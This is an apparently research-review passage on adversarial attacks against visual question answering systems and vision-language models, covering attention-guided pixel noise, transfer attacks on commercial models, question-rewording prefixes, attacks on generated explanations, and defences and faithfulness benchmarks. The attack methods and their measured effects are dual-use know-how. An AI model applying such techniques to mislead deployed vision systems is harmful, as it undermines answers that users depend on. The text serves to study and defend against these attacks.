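The definition exaggerates the difference further because it averages the *squared* change per pixel, so making the noise ten times fainter raises the score a hundredfold. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the team assumes in its formulas, a mean square of 0.0048 corresponds to a typical change of about 18 steps out of 255, close to Xu and colleagues' limit of 20. A value of 0.2 corresponds to about 114 steps, which anyone would notice. Measured in steps, Attend and Attack's lead over Carlini and Wagner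 is about 15-fold instead of 95-fold.

An attack that barely works can also get a high ratio. One that removed 1% of the accuracy with noise of 0.0001 would score 100 and rank first. Giving every attack the same noise limit and comparing the accuracy that remains would be fairer.

### Whether a moved map causes the wrong answer

The team's most interesting claim is that attacks which distort the attention map usually change the answer. It concludes that these attacks work by misdirecting the model's attention. As evidence, it shows one photograph with the question "what is in the top right corner?" The correct answer, "tree", did not change under FGSM or Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the other three attacks changed it to "coca-cola", "chips" and "pole". The team says these three are also the attacks that misdirected the model's attention.

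More examples would make the pattern more convincing, but they would not show that the map caused the error. In a network with one attention layer, a region's feature vector *vᵢ* affects both the region's attention weight and the content the model multiplies by that weight, so altered pixels change both. Stronger attacks will tend to change both more, so moved maps and wrong answers would go together even if the map had nothing to do with the errors.

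Suppose that, of the four regions from the first section, region 1 contains a stop sign and region 2 a street sign. Each region's content is represented by a single number, which is positive if it supports the answer "stop" and negative if it supports "one way". The model multiplies each number by the region's weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. In the unaltered image, the numbers are +2, −3, 0 and 0.

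| Map | Answer | Weights of regions 1–4 | Contents of regions 1–4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moved | Not changed: "stop" | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 | +2, −3, 0, 0 | +0.55 |
| Moved | Changed: "one way" | 0.22, 0.61, 0.08, 0.08 | +2, −3, 0, 0 | −1.38 |
| Not moved | Changed: "one way" | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 | −1, −3, 0, 0 | −1.28 |
| Moved | Not changed: "stop" | 0.22, 0.08, 0.61, 0.08 | +2, −3, 0, 0 | +0.20 |

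In the second row, the weights of the stop sign and the street sign are swapped and the answer changes, although the contents of all four regions are unchanged. In the third row, the heatmap is identical to the original, but region 1 no longer has the features of a stop sign. The brown house that the model called "red" after Cao and colleagues' attack seems to be an example of this. In the last row, the peak moves to an empty region and the model still answers "stop", because the stop sign keeps enough weight to affect the answer more than the street sign does.

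A study of many attacked images could count how often each combination of map movement and answer change occurs. If answers often changed while the map stayed still, an attack would clearly not need to move the map, and if the map often moved without changing the answer, moving it would not be enough. *Attend and Attack* does not include these counts. Counting would also require a rule for when a map has "moved", since almost any change to the pixels shifts the attention weights a little.

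### Swapping the weights

Counting cannot separate the two routes in the common case where the map and the answer change together, because the contents have usually changed too. In the stop sign example, the solution was to run the model on the altered image with the attention weights from the original. If this restores the correct answer, the error needed the shift in attention. The reverse test, which runs the original image with the weights from the altered one, is just as useful because a wrong answer shows that the shift was enough by itself to cause the error.

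Suppose the attack in the example both swaps the weights of regions 1 and 2 and lowers the content of region 1 from +2 to −1. The total is then −2.06. Restoring the original weights gives −1.28 and restoring the original contents gives −1.38. The model answers "one way" in both runs, so either change alone would have been enough to change the answer. Suppose instead that the content of region 1 falls only to +1.5. The attacked total is −1.49, but restoring the original weights gives +0.24 and the model answers "stop" again, so this attack depended on moving the attention. Both cases have the same heatmap before the attack and the same heatmap after it.

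Nobody appears to have published this swap for an attacked VQA image. A general version of the technique, activation patching, is already in use on vision-language models. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Run the model on a clean input and store the internal value of interest.
2. Run it on a corrupted input that leads to a different answer.
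3. Run the corrupted input again with the stored value in place of the corrupted one.
4. Measure how far the gap between the scores of the two answers returns to its clean level.

The last step measures how much of the lost margin is recovered, which is more informative than whether the answer flips. In the first case above, restoring the weights recovers about 30% of the lost margin, and restoring the contents recovers about 26%. The rest is recovered only when both are restored.

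Existing studies use patching for other purposes. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to four families of models, but corrupts the image tokens with random noise strong enough to reduce accuracy to chance. An adversarial image can instead lead the model to one particular wrong answer with high confidence. *V-SEAM* (2025) comes closer to the task because it uses VQA questions and images with an edited object, attribute or relation. However, it restores the whole output of an attention module, which is the weighted sum. This restores the weights and the contents together, so we cannot tell from the result which of them mattered.

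The swap is also harder to define for a VLM than for a 2018 network. In a transformer, the contents are value vectors, one for each token, and each attention head outputs a weighted sum of them. The weights in one layer affect the contents in the next, which affect the weights in the layer after that. An experimenter would have to decide whether to restore the weights in a single layer, throughout the language model, or in the image encoder as well. Attention knockout, which blocks connections instead of restoring them, requires similar decisions.

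### Attacks aimed at the weights or at the contents

Some researchers have designed noise to disturb only the attention weights or only the contents. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) tried to protect privacy by hiding a chosen object from a VLM. They altered 1,000 photographs in which the models could find the object, then asked of each, "Is there any [label] in the image?" One version of the noise lowered the attention weights on the object inside the image encoder, another shrank the object's value vectors, and a third did both. The table shows how often the model still found the object.

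| Model | Noise aimed at weights | Noise aimed at contents | Noise aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.0% | 58.3% | 1.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 28.6% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 14.1% | 10.65% | 6.1% |

Attacking attention was more effective in LLaVA, while attacking content was more effective in the other two models. This difference may be partly because the attack on LLaVA covered only the first layer of the image encoder, while the attacks on the others covered 24 layers. There was also no fixed limit on the noise. Still, the results are evidence against any general rule that attacks always or never work by moving attention.

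Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, found that attacking the value vectors, which carry the content that attention combines, was more effective than attacking the attention weights. They computed a single noise pattern that could be added to any image, changing each pixel by at most 16 steps, and measured how similar the language model's final internal state remained to the original (1 means no change in direction). On VQA-v2 questions, noise aimed at the attention weights in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5's image encoder left a similarity of 0.895, while noise aimed at the value vectors in the same layers reduced it to 0.398. The difference was much smaller for InstructBLIP (0.934 and 0.897) and Qwen2.5-VL (0.954 and 0.930).

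The same study gives good evidence for a common cause. Kim and colleagues aimed the noise only at value vectors in the image encoder, but the language model's attention maps became blurred, and tokens that had received little attention received more. Someone who saw only those maps could easily conclude that the attack had targeted attention.

Ordinary attacks may by default change the content a model attends to more than the attention weights. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) compared the two routes in vision transformers used to classify images or detect objects. Attackers follow the gradient, and the part that ran through the content was typically about 20 times larger than the part that ran through the attention weights, because a softmax weight close to 1 has almost no gradient. A standard attack therefore treats the weights as nearly constant, and any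 change in the attention map is largely a by-product.

Attacking attention directly can be very effective. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a small visible patch in the corner of each image and optimised it so that every other position would attend to it. On one version of the object detector DETR, a standard patch attack lowered the detection score from 54.4 to 31.8, while a patch designed only to attract attention lowered it to 2.1. On a smaller version of DETR with a smaller patch, the two attacks were almost equally effective, lowering the score from 53.0 to 42.1 and 42.2.

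Each of the three studies aimed the noise at either the attention weights or the content of the image regions, but none held the other fixed. Pixel changes that lower a region's attention weight will usually change its content too, so the swap would still be worth running.

### Training the map to stay still

If distorted attention is what makes an attack work, a model whose map is hard to move should be hard to fool. In 2019, three members of the Attend and Attack team built a defence on this idea. Sharma, Kalra and Morency, in *Induced Attention Invariance*, added a penalty to the usual training objective:

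total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* · average of ‖∂*A* / ∂*I*‖²

Here *I* is the image and *A* is the attention scores before softmax. The derivative ∂*A* / ∂*I* measures how much the scores change when the pixels change slightly, so the penalty trains the model to make its scores less sensitive to the pixels. The defence needs no adversarial images during training.

They tested it on three VQA models with FGSM and its iterative and momentum versions. The success rates are the average share of accuracy that the attacks removed.

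| Model | Accuracy without attack, ordinary training | Accuracy without attack, with penalty | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | 60.1% | 59.3% | 28.0% | 12.1% |
| Attention on Attention | 64.5% | 63.8% | 24.9% | 11.8% |
| Bilinear Attention Network | 70.1% | 69.5% | 18.2% | 8.4% |

The penalty more than halved the attacks' success and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. Under the momentum attack, the ordinary models' maps became more diffuse and correlated less with the originals, while the defended models' maps stayed closer to their original shape. This is better evidence than a single photograph that attacks disturb attention, because it covers three models and uses a numerical measure. But Sharma and colleagues did not report the map changes separately for answers that changed and answers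 that stayed the same, so their results cannot be sorted into the four combinations.

The defence does not settle the causal question either. Training can reduce the penalty by making the attention layer respond less to the image features, or by making the features respond less to the pixels. The second change would stabilise the features of each region as well as the attention weights, so the model would become more robust even if attention had played no part in the errors. Sharma and colleagues do not report whether they retrained the image network or kept it frozen. If it was frozen, the results are stronger evidence that the attention weights contributed to the errors. Applying the same kind of penalty to something other than attention, such as the final answer scores, would have been a useful control.

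All three attacks in the tests follow gradients, and the defence works by making certain gradients small, so it may partly hide the changes that cause a wrong answer without stopping them from working. The tests did not include Carlini and Wagner's attack or Attend and Attack itself.

Later work on classifiers gives some reason for this caution. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2018) had already trained image classifiers to keep the maps of clean and attacked images alike. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, applied a similar idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Training on attacked images gave an average accuracy of 29.45% under attack across 16 datasets, and aligning the maps raised it to only 31.71%. Adding a term that kept the maps of clean images close to those of the original model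 raised it to 41.96%. Against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, the complete method led the best rival by only 0.08 percentage points, 30.86% to 30.78%. Their "attention" is also the similarity between each location's features and the text of the label, so it reflects content more than attention weights.

### A borrowed map for attacking commercial models

Attend and Attack needs the victim's attention map, which commercial models do not expose. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* describes SAGA, an attack that takes the map from an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, instead. SAGA extracts the map once, while that model describes the image, so the map does not depend on any question. It then adds noise in stages, starting with the regions that draw the most attention. At each step it changes the pixels so that three public image-text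 models match the picture more closely with a caption the attacker chose. No pixel may change by more than 16 intensity levels.

In a test on 100 items from VQA-v2, SAGA lowered the average accuracy of four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, from 71.34% to 44.25%. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which choose regions at random, lowered it to 46.92% and 47.25%. SAGA did best on three of the four models, but with so few items, its average lead of under three points over M-Attack could be chance.

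The study includes a comparison that Attend and Attack lacked. In image captioning, the researchers kept SAGA's schedule and changed only the regions that received the noise. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded in 49% of cases when the noise went to high-attention regions, 47.2% for random regions and 46.2% for low-attention regions. On Qwen3.8 27B, the figures were 47%, 45% and 43%. Choosing high-attention regions over low-attention ones thus raised success by only 2.8 percentage points on the first model and 4 on the second. The order of the stages made a larger difference. When the researchers kept the high-attention regions but put the stages in three other orders, average success on four models was 40–43%, compared with 49% for SAGA's order.

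The researchers also extracted maps every 60 steps during the attack. In their examples, attention fades from the regions that were brightest at first and grows in the next-brightest ones. They measured the same effect across 1,000 images by attacking only the 10% of patches with the most attention. The average attention weight fell by half in those patches, while it rose by 43% in the next-brightest 10% and by 28% in the rest of the image.

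Some of this movement follows from the arithmetic of softmax. If the score of region 1 in the four-region example drops from 2 to 1, its weight falls from 0.61 to 0.37. The weights must still sum to 1, so the weight of each other region rises by 63%, even though its score hasn't changed. A region can therefore become brighter on the map during an attack just because another region's score fell. In the measured maps the gains were unequal, so the noise also affected scores outside the attacked patches.

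These maps come from Qwen3-VL-8B, so they do not show what happened inside Gemini or GPT-5 mini when those models answered wrongly. Even for the open model, a faded bright spot does not show where the noise is, because attacks on random regions elsewhere in the image also reduced attention to the original bright spot. Most of the lost attention moved to parts of the image that had received little before.

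## Attacks on the written justification of an answer

Many VQA models can also justify an answer in words. Some pick the answer first and then write an explanation for it, while others generate the two together, as in "no because there are no people in the picture". The answer and explanation depend on the same image and question, so an attack that changes the answer can change the explanation too. The new explanation may contradict the answer or the image, or make a wrong answer sound right.

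### Changing the wording of the question

Researchers changed questions to attack answers before they attacked explanations. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied the model from *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, which was also the victim in *Attend and Attack*. They measured how much each word of a question contributed to the answer, using a method called integrated gradients:

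contribution of word *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*

Here *x* is the question, *x′* is an empty question and *F* is the probability of the answer. As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the empty question to the real one, and the formula adds up the gradients along the way. The words' contributions sum to the total change in probability. If the answer "very" has a probability of 0.2 with the empty question and 0.9 with the real one, the contributions sum to 0.7.

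Generic words such as "what" and "how" often received the most credit, and nouns received surprisingly little. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the model correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when "symmetrical" was changed to "spherical", and when asked how fast the bricks were speaking. When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet", the model kept its answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

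They then built phrases from the influential generic words and added them before every question. For comparison, they tried phrases made of words with little influence.

| Words added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| All three influential phrases combined | 19% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
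| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| All three comparison phrases combined | 46.9% |

The best-known result, a drop in accuracy from 61.1% to 19%, combines three attacks, so a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly under all three. A single phrase roughly halves the accuracy. Combining the comparison phrases in the same way lowers accuracy by 14 points, so choosing influential words accounts for about 28 of the 42 points lost.

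Rewording a question affects newer models much less on average. In *OpenView* (2025), GPT-5 got both the answer and the rationale right for 59.74% of the original questions and 59.57% of the reworded ones. But individual answers can still change in ways that cancel out in the average. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) checked individual answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" Only about half of its answers stayed the same under every rephrasing and every small change to the image, such as a shift of a few pixels. These stable answers were more often correct.

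Simple questions are less sensitive to wording. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested eight ways of asking for an object's colour, and three open models gave consistent results across all eight in an average of 81.7% of cases.

### How "clean" became "neat"

In *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked natural language explanations (NLE) by changing wording. The system they attacked combined image features with DistilGPT2, a small language model. They tested it on VQA-X and on A-OKVQA, a dataset whose questions require common-sense knowledge.

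The text attack uses an existing program, BERT-Attack, to replace words in the question with near-synonyms. A language model trained to fill in blanks proposes the replacements, and the program ranks the resulting questions by fluency. It then compares sentence vectors and discards any question whose similarity to the original is below 0.8.

In the main example, the original question is "Is this room clean?" and the human answer is "yes", with the explanation "Everything is spotless and in its place." The attack changes "clean" to "neat". The model still answers "yes", so a test that scored only the answer would not detect a problem, but its explanation is now "There is a toilet and a sink." This is true of the photograph but gives no reason to call the room neat, since a dirty bathroom has a toilet and a sink too. The model could give a relevant reason for the same picture. When the question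 was "Is this rooms clean?", it mentioned the lack of dirt and stains on the walls.

In another example, the question "Is this at an event?" becomes "Is this at an invitational?" The model's answer changes from "yes" to "no", with the explanation that there are no people in the picture, although the photograph shows people in costume. "No" may be the right answer, because an invitational is a kind of competition and not a synonym for "event", but the explanation is false either way.

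The image attack erases an object and fills the gap with a diffusion model. To choose the object, a program lists those that appear in the image and the explanation but not in the question or answer, then picks the most frequent one. People can see this change, unlike the faint noise in earlier attacks. It should not affect the answer, but it sometimes does. After the attack removed a dog from a picture of a pond, the model answered "yes" to "Is this the ocean?" and explained that there were trees and a lake. In another case, the model correctly answered that a colour photograph was not old, but explained "It is in black and white", which contradicts the image and would better support the opposite answer.

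### How the study measured inconsistency

Yeh and colleagues compared each explanation with one written by a person, rather than counting contradictions like these. They mostly used scores designed for machine translation and summarisation, such as BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares word meanings. They calculated the scores for all explanations and again for only those that accompanied a correct answer.

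Word overlap is a poor measure of whether an explanation makes sense. The irrelevant toilet-and-sink explanation shares two of its seven words ("is" and "and") with one reference, "Everything is spotless and in its place", so its single-word overlap score against that reference is 0.29. The much better explanation, "There is no dirt or stains on the walls", shares only one of its nine words ("is") and scores 0.11.

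The synonym attack did only slightly more damage than making a noun plural. BLEU for two-word phrases was 4% lower on VQA-X, and METEOR, another overlap score, was 1.9% lower on A-OKVQA. For the image attack, Yeh and colleagues also rated the explanations out of 5 for correctness and grasp of context, using a method developed for video chatbots. The table compares object removal with DR and SSP, two attacks that add noise to disturb the image features.

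| Dataset | Attack | Explanation correctness, all answers | Explanation correctness, right answers only | Grasp of context, right answers only | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | DR | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.26 | 74.1% |
| VQA-X | SSP | 2.72 | 2.98 | 3.19 | 72.6% |
| VQA-X | Object removal | 2.20 | 2.39 | 2.57 | 70.1% |
| A-OKVQA | DR | 2.22 | 3.09 | 3.44 | 36.8% |
| A-OKVQA | SSP | 2.26 | 3.00 | 3.36 | 38.7% |
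| A-OKVQA | Object removal | 1.93 | 2.72 | 3.04 | 33.3% |

On VQA-X, accuracy was only 2.5 points lower under object removal than under SSP, but explanations of correct answers scored 0.59 lower. Object removal therefore seems to damage the explanation more than the answer. But the table has no row for unaltered images, so it does not show how much any of the attacks lowered the scores. Object removal also has an advantage in lowering explanation scores, because it erases something that the reference explanation mentions. If the attack erases a dog, for example, a model that truthfully leaves the dog out loses points because the reference still cites it.

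### Supplying outside knowledge

To remedy the synonym attack, Yeh and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a short statement of relevant knowledge for each question. They added this statement to the model's input and fine-tuned the model until its accuracy returned to the original level. For the bathroom question, the statement began "Cleanliness is determined by the absence of dirt, dust, or clutter." The model's explanation for its "yes" was then "there is no dirt or clutter on the floor."

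The explanation scores improved, but this example shows why that may not mean the model paid more attention to the image. The new explanation closely follows the wording of the supplied statement, and the model could have written it without checking the floor. The new explanation is more plausible than "There is a toilet and a sink", but not necessarily more faithful. Supplying the same statement with a picture of a dirty bathroom would be a useful check.

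GPT-4o also seems to have had information from the original questions, whereas someone defending a live system would see only the attacked ones. The knowledge about cleanliness and events matches the original questions, while the attacked questions are about neatness and an invitational. Yeh and colleagues likewise describe using knowledge from a question about a "dress" to help with an attacked question about a "gown". The statements can also be irrelevant. For example, one statement for a question about a dress was about the dress whose colours people argued about online in 2015.

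### Explanations that fit the wrong answer

Users can tell that something is wrong when an explanation is contradictory, but an explanation that supports a wrong answer is harder to catch. An attacker may produce one without trying to. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked three VLMs that wrote a rationale before choosing from a list of answers. In their basic attack, they altered the image with the sole aim of changing the letter of the chosen answer. When the attack succeeded, the rationale also changed in 100% of cases for MiniGPT4, 98% for LLaVA and 84% for OpenFlamingo.

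These figures include any change to the rationale, even a trivial one, but some of the new rationales fitted the wrong answer well. In one example, the model mistook a panda for a bison and described the image as a "black and white photograph of a bison", attributing the panda's colours to the photograph. Like the attention map that moved to the street sign in Xu and colleagues' example, this rationale makes the wrong answer look like an ordinary mistake.

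Writing the rationale first gave the models some protection. The test used only questions that the models had answered correctly with a rationale before the attack. On A-OKVQA, the attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 0.7% when it answered directly and to 36.2% when it wrote a rationale first. Wang, Han and colleagues then designed an attack that also made the model skip the rationale, which lowered accuracy to 12.0%. A user who had asked for an explanation would get only a wrong answer.

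Attackers can also aim directly for an explanation that matches the wrong answer. *JECA²* (Qian, 2026) showed that an attack on models that detect manipulated photographs can produce both a wrong verdict and an explanation that supports it.

### Whether the text describes what the model saw

Explanations can be wrong even without an attack. A description of a single picture may sound right only because it would fit most similar pictures. *SPD-Faith Bench* makes such generic descriptions less useful by asking models to compare two nearly identical photographs. Of its 3,000 pairs, 2,000 have one difference and 1,000 have two to five. Each difference is in an object's colour, position or presence.

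One test asks a model whether two pictures are the same and, separately, whether they are different. A model that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself. GPT-4o did this for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so for 16.5% and 37.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% on the easy pairs to 12.2% on the hard ones, but only because it missed more of the differences. It called 90.1% of the hard pairs the same, compared with 76.0% of the easy ones.

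In another test, the model has to count the differences and then describe that many. GPT-4o checks how many of the described differences are real. The best of the 12 models, GLM-4.5V, reached 58.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 40.4%, GPT-4o 39.3% and MiniCPM-V-2.6, the lowest, 23.4%.

*SPD-Faith Bench* interprets the gap between counting and describing as a sign that models see the differences but misreport them. GLM-4.5V, for example, scored 92.5% on counting. But the counting score is generous, because it gives partial credit for near misses:

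score = max(0, 1 − |reported number − true number| / true number)

A model that always answered "three" would score 0.5 on pairs with two differences, 1 on pairs with three, 0.75 on pairs with four and 0.6 on pairs with five. Given how many pairs have two or three differences, it would average between 69% and 77% even though it used no image. GPT-4o's 82.0% is therefore only weak evidence that it detected the differences it failed to describe. The test also encourages models to make up differences, since a model that has counted too many must then describe some that don't exist.

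The stronger evidence comes from comparing the text with attention maps, which reveals two kinds of failure. In "perceptual blindness", the model puts almost no attention on the region that changed and guesses. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", the model attends to the right region but describes the object wrongly. *SPD-Faith Bench* illustrates both with individual examples. In the second kind, the attention map shows only where the model attended, so the model may have misperceived the object before generating the text. The false description could then be faithful to the model's perception.

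The share of attention on the image also falls as Qwen2.5-VL writes its reasoning. This suggests the later parts of an explanation rely less directly on the image, though some image information may still reach them through the earlier text. SAGE, a proposed correction, raises the attention weights on the image, reduces the influence of other parts of the network when they seem to override it, and favours words that become less likely when the relevant region is covered. With SAGE, 33.7% of the differences Qwen2.5-VL-7B described were real, up from 29.5%.

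### Swapping the image in the middle of an answer

Reasoning models often write phrases like "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether the models really do so. They made 800 pairs of similar images in which a small detail changes the answer to the same question, using problems from mathematics and academic subjects. The test has four steps:

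1. The model reasons about the first image and reaches an answer.
2. The researchers replace the image with the second one but keep the model's reasoning.
3. They add "Wait, let me check the image again" to the end of the reasoning.
4. The model continues writing, and its new answer counts as correct only if it fits the second image.

The table shows results for some of the 15 open models. The "thinking" versions write long chains of reasoning before answering.

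| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL Instruct | 63.3% | 29.0% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL Thinking | 79.9% | 19.6% |

The models could handle both images separately, with accuracy differing by at most 6.3 points. The inserted sentence did not explain the low accuracy either. The two Qwen thinking models wrote similar phrases on their own in 93% and 97% of their answers, and swapping the image at those points gave almost the same accuracy, about 35%. The existing reasoning mattered much more, and the model answered correctly more often when Shi and colleagues kept less of it.

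The models did much better when the request came from the user. When a separate message asked Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking to check the image again, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%, although its earlier reasoning was still there. Its attention to the image also rose about twice as much as it did after the inserted sentence. To test whether attention mattered, Shi and colleagues doubled the weights on all image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking while it continued after the swap. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. Too little attention to the image was therefore part of the cause, but probably not all of it, because normal accuracy was 76.0%.

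The experiment is relevant to ordinary errors, even though images aren't swapped in ordinary conversations and it is usually reasonable for a model to rely on its own notes. A model that has misread a picture also has notes that conflict with the image. If it then writes that it will look again, that is little evidence that it has checked, but a request from the user may make it check. Even a real second look may not help against an adversarial image, because the altered pixels are still there.

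### Editing the evidence that an explanation cites

An explanation mentions things in the picture, so researchers can change those things and see what the model writes next. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) automated this test in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. A language model picks out the evidence cited in an explanation, and an image editor alters that evidence in the picture. The tested model answers the same question again, and a judge model checks whether the new answer and explanation both fit the change. On 120 questions, the pass rates of five models ranged from 43.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision to 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

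The choice of judge had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.4% when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family, but 55.5% when the judge was a Qwen model.

The 2025 version required the output to change whenever the cited evidence did, which is too strict when an answer has several good reasons. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights should not change the answer. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, therefore accept the old answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer mentions the headlights. They also added a check that the edit mostly affects the intended object.

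In the main example, a model justifies its answer about a racket by citing the strings. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's. The model gives the same answer and still cites the missing strings.

The new benchmark has 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relationships, chosen partly because changes to the image should matter. Six models passed between 44% and 60% of the tests. After one edit, 58–71% of the answers fitted the new image, compared with 46–62% of the explanations. So models sometimes updated the answer correctly but still cited evidence that was no longer there. They did worst on spatial questions, where they passed only 22–43%. Two people independently checked 100 of the tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They agreed with each other on 88, and the automatic judge matched them on 83 of those.

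Explanations therefore tracked the image in about half of these tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 60%. The scores combine answers that were originally right with those that were wrong, so explanations of wrong answers may be more or less reliable than the overall scores indicate.

A failure is more informative than a pass. If the strings are gone and the explanation still mentions them, the model cannot have taken that detail from the new image. But a model can pass even if the detail it cites never affected its answer. For example, if a model identifies a game as tennis and cites the green court, and an editor then turns the court blue, the model can pass by answering "tennis" again and citing the blue court.

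## Wrong answers given while attending to the right place

Most wrong answers occur without an attack. A model may misread an ordinary photograph or receipt even when its attention map highlights the right spot. It may have detected the evidence there but failed to use it, or it may have attended to the right patches without detecting the detail that mattered. The map looks the same in both cases, so researchers have combined maps with other measurements to distinguish the two failures.

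### Attention to the evidence, layer by layer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, studied such errors in six VLMs from the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families. They used four datasets of questions about text in pictures, including signs, scanned documents and receipts. For each question, people had drawn boxes around the evidence for the answer.

The team first measured how attention divides between text and image. For each layer, they divided the average attention weight of an image token by the average across all tokens, so a ratio of 0.6 means an image token gets 60% of the average. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention concentrates on the text in the early layers and this ratio rises in deeper layers, but a text token gets more attention than an image token in every layer.

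LLaVA's first layer spreads its attention almost evenly across the image. Layers 6 to 11 give the image little attention and show no clear pattern, while layers 16 to 26 concentrate on a few patches that tend to match the evidence boxes.

In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues measured attention on patches inside and outside the boxes, separately for right and wrong answers. In the deeper layers of all six models, patches inside the boxes received more attention even when the answer was wrong. They call this pattern "seeing but not believing". In one example, the deep layers attend to the right region, but the model wrongly connects "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the terms often occur together in its training data. In other examples, the model refuses to answer or gives only part of the answer.

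To measure how well a layer finds the evidence, the team paired every patch inside the boxes with every patch outside and calculated the fraction of pairs in which the inside patch had the larger weight. Random weights would average 0.5. The layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 0.84 on a sample of 100 questions, and its four best layers averaged 0.92. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.80. The best layers were in the middle of the LLaVA models but near the output in the Qwen models.

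This score depends only on the ranking of the patches. In the four-region example from the first section, the weights were 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If region 2 contains the evidence, it outranks two of the other three regions, so the layer scores 0.67 even though region 1 has almost three times the weight of region 2. A layer can therefore score well when the brightest spot on its map is outside the evidence.

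### Highlighting the evidence in the image

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct errors by making the attended regions stand out:

1. Run a model on the image and question, and average the maps from the tenth of its layers that locate evidence best.
2. Smooth the map, after removing any isolated patch with more than ten times the weight of each of its neighbours.
3. Multiply each pixel by 0.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* is the map's value at that point. The most attended areas keep their brightness, and the least attended lose half of it.
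4. Ask the question again with the new image.

The table shows the average share of correct answers on the four datasets.

| Model | Source of the map | Original image | Highlighted image | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5% | 49.6% | 11.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4% | 54.1% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Itself | 73.4% | 78.4% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Itself | 69.3% | 75.8% | 6.5 |
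| Gemma-3-4B | Itself | 56.6% | 61.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Itself | 69.3% | 75.3% | 6.0 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3% | 83.2% | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3% | 82.9% | 3.6 |

Extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 took too much memory, so the team used Qwen's maps for those models. LLaVA-NeXT's gain of 11.1 points, the largest, therefore shows that a weaker model does better when a stronger one marks the relevant region, but not whether LLaVA-NeXT had attended to that region itself. About 60% of that gain comes from one dataset, TextVQA, where accuracy rose from 48.4% to 75.3%. The models that used their own maps gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

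The prompt for the highlighted images also added the instruction "Only use words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region". This could help even without highlighting, because the answers are usually words in the picture. A different instruction, to focus on the most relevant evidence, hardly affected LLaVA-NeXT 7B's accuracy on TextVQA, but it raised the word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers from 27.8% to 44.0%. The wording of a prompt can evidently change the form of the answers a great deal. It would help to test two controls, the new instruction with an unchanged image and the same darkening with a randomly placed bright region.

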